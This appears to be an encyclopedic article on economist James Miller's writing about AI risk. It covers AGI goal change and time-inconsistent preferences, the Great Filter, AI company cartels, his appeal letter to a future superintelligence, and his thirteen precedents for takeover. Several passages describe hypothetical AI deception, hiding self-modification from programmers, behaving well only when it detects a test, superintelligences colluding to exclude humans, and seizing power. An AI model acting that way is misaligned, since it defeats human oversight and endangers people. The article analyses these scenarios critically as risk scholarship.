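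The reviewer who raised updateless decision theory also worried that people would cite the paper as a reason not to fear AGI. Even if AGIs eventually blend their goals, the blend depends on the goals each started with, so humanity would have no say in it if it built a paperclip maximizer. An earlier version was titled *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. After the review, Miller and colleagues added "strong" to the title and stated in the abstract that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about AGI risk. They also changed their story so that paperclips become only a small part of what the AGI cares about, but it still spends enough resources on them to have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

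Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made a more hopeful case about less powerful AIs, arguing that an AI that isn't confident of defeating humanity has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. Changing its goals could make its offer to cooperate believable, if people could verify the change.

All of this assumes that an AGI would have reasonably consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this in language models by having them choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility function to the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This is some evidence for the assumption, but the models were only answering questions about hypothetical choices, and the utility function was inferred from their answers, so Alice could not check it in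 the code.

### Addiction and impatience

Two other papers use economic models of human weaknesses. The title of Miller's 2018 chapter "A Rationally Addicted Artificial Superintelligence" refers to the theory of rational addiction, which economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy set out in 1988. In their model, past consumption of an addictive good makes a person worse off but also makes the next dose more valuable. The addict foresees this and may still choose to start. A superintelligence with such a utility function could want far more of something in its tenth year than in its first, even though the function had not changed. Programmers who tested it only in the first year could badly underestimate how much it would eventually want.

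Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply hyperbolic discounting to artificial general intelligence. Economists usually assume that people discount the future by a fixed percentage per period, so they never change their minds about two future rewards just because the dates get closer. Paul Samuelson proposed this assumption in 1937 and stressed that it was arbitrary. A hyperbolic discounter might instead divide each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, this agent values a reward of 16 on Tuesday at 8 and a reward of 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it prefers to wait for the larger reward. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the smaller one. The agent is rational by economists' definition, but it can't trust its future self to follow its plans.

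Such an AGI sees its future self as another agent whose behavior it wants to influence. It could rewrite its utility function on Monday so that it keeps using Monday's weights forever. But its programmers might have blocked such changes, or it might not want them to find out that it can make them. It could also constrain its future self by, for example, making it less intelligent and so more willing to defer to the earlier plan. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can, since an AGI that disagrees with its future self is harder to align with people. This may be difficult with AIs that learn from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fit the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made between earlier and later sums of money better than the standard curve did.

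Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and Armstrong also proposed chess as a testing ground for AIs that only answer questions.

### The silent sky and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the universe has an enormous number of planets but shows no sign of other civilizations. One explanation is a Great Filter, a step that almost nothing gets past on the way from lifeless matter to a civilization spreading through space. Humanity is already past the filter if the hard step is the origin of life, but still has it ahead if civilizations nearly always destroy themselves.

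Miller and Debbie Felton, his co-author on the Greek myth papers, addressed the problem in "The Fermi Paradox, Bayes' Rule, and Existential Risk Management", which the journal *Futures* published in 2016. Bayes' rule is a way to revise beliefs by multiplying the initial probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if it were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

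Suppose, for illustration, that life is either common or rare, that civilizations usually either survive or perish, and that each of the four combinations starts with a 25% chance. If life were common and civilizations usually survived, we would expect to see them, so the silence practically rules out that combination. The other three now have a one-third chance each, which raises the chance that civilizations usually perish from 50% to 67%. If scientists then found that life had also begun independently on another planet, the only remaining combination would be that life is common and civilizations usually perish. This is presumably why Miller titled a 2020 Quillette column "Microbes on Venus May Herald Human Extinction".

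These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone who begins 90% sure that life is rare should raise their estimate of the chance that civilizations perish from 50% to only about 53%. Finding microbes on another planet would also be less alarming if the hard step came between microbes and intelligent animals.

An AGI that killed its makers probably isn't the filter. Omohundro argued that AIs with almost any goal would seek more matter and energy, so a murderous AGI should spread through space and be at least as visible as the civilization it replaced. If a filter ahead stops nearly every civilization before anything can spread, it will probably stop humanity before such an AGI can take over. In *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018), Miller therefore treats the filter and the murderous AGI as anti-correlated dangers, with humanity at risk from at most one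 of them. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make people more optimistic about survival than convincing evidence for only one. He presented the idea at workshops in Gothenburg, where, according to the blog post *Don't Worry*, Häggström had helped bring about a research program on existential risk.

Miller used Bayesian models to reach this result, and a toy model with different numbers shows how it can happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the filter will destroy humanity, a 20% chance that an AGI will, and a 60% chance that neither will. Suppose also that our detection methods are equally likely to be perfect or worthless. Perfect methods give a warning only about a real danger, while worthless ones give each warning half the time at random. If we get only the AGI warning, the chance of doom rises from 40% to 67%. If we get both warnings, our methods must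 be worthless, because at most one of the dangers is real. The warnings then tell us nothing about either danger, so the chance of doom is still 40%.

The word "possibly" matters because a different model gives the opposite answer. Suppose each warning is four times as likely if its own danger is real as if it isn't, and the two warnings share no source of error. The first warning then raises the chance of doom from 40% to 63%, and the second raises it to 73%. The second warning is good news only if it casts enough doubt on the first. The assumption that at most one danger is real could also be wrong. An AGI might kill its makers and then shut down or stay on its home planet, in which case unfriendly AGI could itself be the Great Filter.

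## Essays, podcast and ties to the rationalist and transhumanist communities

Miller has published much of his recent writing about AI on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, whose members write about sound reasoning and AI risk. He says he has written there since the site began. He posts essays on AI under the name James_Miller, along with links and notes on nuclear weapons, the genetics of intelligence and exercises for children's working memory.

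He also has ties to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. According to Smith College, he is a member of Alcor, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Alcor's members have an unusual stake in AI because an aligned superintelligence might work out how to revive them, but a misaligned one might leave nobody alive to do it.

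Miller released 64 episodes of his podcast, *Future Strategist*, from 2016 to 2024. In April 2023 he and Robin Hanson discussed AI risk, including why superintelligent machines might let people keep their property. Miller used that idea in an essay the next month. He also interviewed Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip "Dilbert", in 2016, and talked with the physicist Steve Hsu about IQ and genetic engineering in 2017.

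### Why the miners keep digging

In many of his essays, Miller asks why people would keep building something they think could kill them. "Allegory On AI Risk, Game Theory, and Mithril" (2017) extends his analogy of the mine and the monster from investors to workers. It is set in Tolkien's Middle-earth, where dwarves mining a precious metal called mithril may wake a monster, the Balrog, if they dig too deep. A dwarf named Bifur turns down a mining job because he fears the Balrog, and Thorin, who wants to hire him, tries to change his mind.

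Thorin points out that others will keep digging whatever Bifur does. Kings need mithril for their armies, so even a king who cares about his people won't stop. Bifur says that refusing the job would at least slow the digging. Thorin replies that the company hires as many miners as is profitable, so it would just hire someone else. If Bifur mined gold instead, the gold company would hire one dwarf fewer, and that dwarf could mine mithril. Thorin argues that Bifur would do more good by taking the job and paying a wizard to work on a spell for controlling the Balrog.

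Thorin's argument holds only if plenty of equally good miners will take the job at the same wage. If miners are scarce, Bifur's refusal raises wages a little, which attracts some replacements but also leads the company to hire fewer people. When workers and employers respond equally strongly to wages, each refusal reduces the number of miners by half a miner. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of top researchers, so a refusal from one of them probably matters more than Thorin admits.

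One LessWrong reader complained that Miller had set up the allegory to force its conclusion. Miller answered that he is a teacher and had written it to communicate his beliefs about AI. That seems fair, but it means the allegory explains his view without giving evidence for it.

He made the same case directly in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (2024), and was more careful about workers. He wrote that someone who quits an AI company slows it down only to the extent that they are better at the job than their replacement. A reader replied that this doesn't excuse a chief executive, who decides how much of the company's money goes to making AI more powerful.

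The essay is mainly about externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A noisy bakery can compensate its neighbors with money or free bread. A bakery that pollutes a whole city's air has too many victims for private deals, but the city's government can regulate it. Countries must cooperate to control pollution that spreads worldwide, and politicians have little reason to act if the harm comes much later. AI risk has all of these problems, and people also disagree about whether AI is harmful at all. Miller, who wrote a free-market textbook, concludes that markets are likely leading humanity toward an uncontrollable superintelligence that would probably kill everyone.

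His tentative remedy is to let the existing AI companies collude. Economists usually oppose cartels because their members charge more and innovate less, but Miller wants AI companies to innovate less. He admits the companies could become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world.

A reader objected that each company would have a large incentive to cheat. Legalizing the cartel would help, since cartels often fall apart partly because courts won't enforce their agreements. If collusion were legal, the companies could sign a contract to slow down, admit inspectors and pay heavy penalties for cheating. Companies that never sign, especially foreign ones, are a harder problem, and high profits would attract more of them.

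*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, supports part of Miller's argument. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts them toward speed and raises the risk that AGI ends in disaster. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This resembles the market failure Miller describes, but it is a result from a model and leaves open whether a cartel would hold together.

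The reader who raised cheating also doubted that governments could do better, since they had failed to coordinate on eliminating nuclear weapons. But he thought they could restrict specialized AI chips the way they restrict plutonium. Miller said this gave him hope that governments could slow AI development if they had the will. Another reply said that government laboratories, with unlimited money and no private competitors, might speed it up.

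Miller thinks that optimism about controlling AI could make governments even more dangerous. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, an essay for the online magazine Aporia, he argues that a war over Taiwan becomes rational if leaders believe AI is safe and will give whoever controls it absolute dominance. He doesn't explain the link, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Asking a superintelligence for mercy

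In 2020, when Miller and his co-authors proposed chess as a testing ground for question-answering AIs, he thought it plausible that people would be extremely cautious with powerful AI. By 2023, he expected companies to put it online soon after it became profitable. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), written for a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he estimated humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40%.

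He is pessimistic about alignment partly because of what he calls the King Lear problem. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters profess their love, and rewards the two who are lying. Miller imagines two AIs competing for our trust. One cares equally about people and paperclips and never deceives us. The other cares nothing for us and says whatever will win our trust. The honest AI admits it has other priorities, so the liar can use the admission against it. We can't rely on past behavior to choose between them either, because Lear's daughters changed only once they had power over him, and we can't safely test a superintelligence by giving it power over us.

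Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Miller on Twitter that AI assistants won't want to take over unless someone builds that drive into them, just as few of the smartest scientists want to become leaders. Miller answers that an AI might seek power as a means to something else. Even if people could build AIs that act only as tools, he expects AIs that act on their own to outcompete those tools.

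Miller's best hope is that even misaligned superintelligences would find it useful to keep people alive. He argues that if there are several superintelligences, they will probably want to trade, and trade works better when everyone respects property. One that killed people and took their belongings would set a precedent that a stronger rival might later apply to it. People need only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources, so a superintelligence would give up little by sparing them to avoid that danger. Miller suggests that an economist might notice, and a philosopher might miss, that any group of intelligent agents can probably make use of markets and prices.

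The weakness of this argument is that powerful agents can respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. Miller himself later gave an example in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026). During the Scramble for Africa, European states negotiated over how to divide the territory and largely ignored the Africans who lived there. The superintelligences might not need a precedent anyway. Miller and his co-authors suggested in their 2020 paper on goals that AGIs could show each other their code, which could let them form a reliable alliance that excludes people.

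Miller saw the second problem and suggested that if people can't learn to read the minds of superintelligences, they might need to make those minds unreadable even to other superintelligences. A reader thought that anyone who couldn't build a readable superintelligence couldn't build a provably unreadable one either. Miller said the reader might be right.

He also suggested that aliens might save us from a superintelligence. He gave a 10% chance that aliens are nearby, a 50% chance that they would stop it from exterminating us, and a 50% chance that they would do so without killing us themselves. Multiplying these gives a 2.5% chance that we survive this way. He called the estimate pessimistic, but the 10% is a guess based partly on UFO sightings by the US Navy, and the other two figures are based on even less evidence.

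Two months earlier, Miller had addressed the machines directly. He wrote *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023) with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller, who was studying computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It is a letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity for selfish reasons, and it invited readers to share copies so that it would end up in the training data of future AIs. The reasons include:

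- **Option value:** people might turn out to be useful, and reviving them could cost more than keeping them.
- **Traps:** somebody may have hidden code in the AI that harms it if it attacks.
- **Simulation:** the AI may be living in a test run by people who will punish it for killing anyone.
- **Mistaken goals:** the AI may have misunderstood what it wants.
- **Aliens:** other civilizations may not trust a machine that exterminated its makers.

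The letter's argument doesn't depend on any of these being likely. Suppose sparing humanity would use one billionth of the AI's resources, while killing everyone carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The expected loss from killing everyone is then a thousand times larger than the resources needed to spare them. But an equally small chance of being punished for sparing us would cancel this out, and one reader noted that assumptions as implausible as the letter's could be made for the other side. The simulation argument best withstands this objection, since people who simulate their own history probably like people. But an AI that behaves well because it fears a test will stop once it is confident that there isn't one.

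How much a machine would give up by keeping people alive also depends on timing. If it controlled a galaxy, this would take a trivial share of its resources. But it would have to decide while still confined to Earth, sharing its only planet with people who might turn it off or build a rival.

Another reader answered in the role of an AI that cares only about making squiggles. It would keep people alive while it worked out its best strategy, since this would take few resources and they might be useful, but it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Someone else worried that an AI persuaded to keep people alive might not give them lives worth living. The letter asks for conditions at least as good as today's, but most of its arguments only give the AI a reason to keep some people alive.

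A critic wrote a counter-letter, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, that tried to answer the original letter's arguments one by one but conceded that some were valid. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updated the original with arguments meant to be less centered on humans.

### Thirteen kinds of disaster

Miller's longest recent essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, came out in January 2026 on LessWrong and in the journal *SuperIntelligence*. Warnings about superintelligence are easy to dismiss because nobody has ever built one. Miller responds by breaking the danger into thirteen risks and showing that something similar to each has already gone wrong. The table gives one of his examples for each risk.

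| Risk from superintelligence | Precedent |
|---|---|
| A stronger agent takes over | Cortés conquers the Aztecs |
| Almost any goal leads to seeking power | Revolutionaries with very different ideals all seize the army and the press |
| Hired power turns on its employer | Rome's Praetorian Guard auctions off the throne |
| An AI pursues the wrong measure | Chinese suppliers add melamine to milk to pass protein tests |
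| Events move too fast for people to control | Knight Capital's trading software loses $440 million in 45 minutes |
| An AI rewrites people's values | A fungus steers ants to where it can spread |
| Competition punishes caution | Athletes take drugs to keep up with rivals who do |
| An efficient system runs on suffering | Rubber quotas in the Congo Free State lead to mutilation and forced labor |
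| Bystanders bear the risk | Leaded gasoline harms children's brains |
| Leaders knowingly gamble on disaster | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
| Testing rewards deception | Volkswagen's engines run cleanly only during emissions tests |
| Nobody can afford to turn it off | Governments bail out banks that are too big to fail |
| Goals drift over time | Harvard stops being a college for Puritan ministers |

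Miller had already written about Cortés in January 2024. In the 2026 essay he stresses that Cortés defeated a far larger empire through timing, terror and alliances with peoples who resented Aztec rule. A superintelligence would have a much bigger planning advantage, so it might also need few resources of its own at the start.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had used the same example. He noted that Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, but he cautioned that such cases don't prove anything about AI. Readers told him he had underrated disease, since smallpox devastated the Aztecs during the war. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped that limit after reading three long histories.

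The alliances seem more relevant to AI than the disease does. Cortés's allies did most of the fighting because they wanted to defeat a local enemy, and they ended up under Spanish rule too. An early superintelligence without robots would also need people to act for it, and it could recruit companies and governments that want to beat their rivals. This supports Miller's warning but also suggests a defense, since its plan would fail if enough people refused to help. Europeans also sometimes lost despite having better weapons. In 1521, the year the Aztec capital fell, warriors on the Philippine island of Mactan killed Ferdinand Magellan and drove off his men.

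Miller uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many ChatGPT users had come to love, as one example of the risk that turning off an AI could have consequences that nobody would accept. When OpenAI tried to replace the model, users protested until the company brought it back. GPT-4o presumably didn't plan this, and Miller argues that a superintelligence could do far more by deliberately cultivating loyal users inside important institutions.

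This example shows that attachment can make a company hesitate, but not that it would keep a dangerous system running. OpenAI was replacing one product with another, and bringing back the old one was a cheap way to keep customers happy. In February 2026, a month after Miller's essay appeared, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite new protests. His stronger example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Its designers built in no security in 1989, and engineers have patched it ever since because switching it off would stop the internet.

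Miller describes nine armed forces that turned on the rulers who employed them. These cases show that such betrayals are possible, but not how often they happen, because he doesn't count the forces that stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guards who died defending Louis XVI in 1792. Nine betrayals would be half of 18 hirings but only 1% of 900. Even a 1% chance of betrayal would be far too high if the mercenary could kill everyone, so the list gives good reasons for precautions. It gives much less support to his estimate that humanity will probably not survive.

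One of the nine cases is about Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Haiti to crush a slave rebellion, but some of them joined the rebels. Napoleon had failed to control those soldiers, but they had better values than he did. This could mean that a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous when the person giving the orders is in the wrong.

In a comment, Miller agreed that the essay would have been stronger if it had included successful defenses, which some of his own examples contain. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test, and something similar might work on an AI that behaves well only when it detects monitoring. The Janissaries, an Ottoman corps, killed one reforming sultan and blocked the reforms of another before a later sultan destroyed them in 1826. But these defenses all came after serious harm, which would be too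 late against a superintelligence that killed everyone.

### Writing with AI

Miller wrote *Precedents* with extensive help from AI, as part of an effort to rebuild the intellectual life that a stroke had disrupted. He had already used AI in earlier essays. GPT-4 wrote one paragraph of his 2023 contest essay, about AIs that might find it useful to cooperate with people, as he disclosed in a footnote. He ended *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* with a note that GPT-4 had assisted him. A reader asked what that meant, since it could cover anything from correcting spelling to writing the first draft. Miller explained that he had mostly asked GPT-4 to find sentences it could improve and then rewrite them.

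Around April 2026, LessWrong automatically rejected another essay he had written with AI help, on why AI is going to destroy most jobs. Miller objected in *James_Miller's Shortform*, his page for brief posts, saying that he had spent considerable time on the essay and that the forum had published *Precedents*, which by then had a score of 156 from readers' votes. None of the posts listed on his profile from late 2016 to 2024 had scored above 45.

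The score is good evidence that readers won't necessarily think less of an essay written with AI help. It is weaker evidence against the filter, because a forum has to handle AI-assisted writing from everyone, and most people who submit it probably put in less work than Miller did. An automatic filter can't easily measure how much thought went into an essay, which is also what the reader in 2024 wanted to know.

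Miller had already raised the rejected essay's subject in Aporia, where he asked whether people would still be employable in five or ten years and, if not, why parents should push teenagers through pointless homework to get them into college. He still teaches at Smith, whose website lists his office hours for fall 2026.
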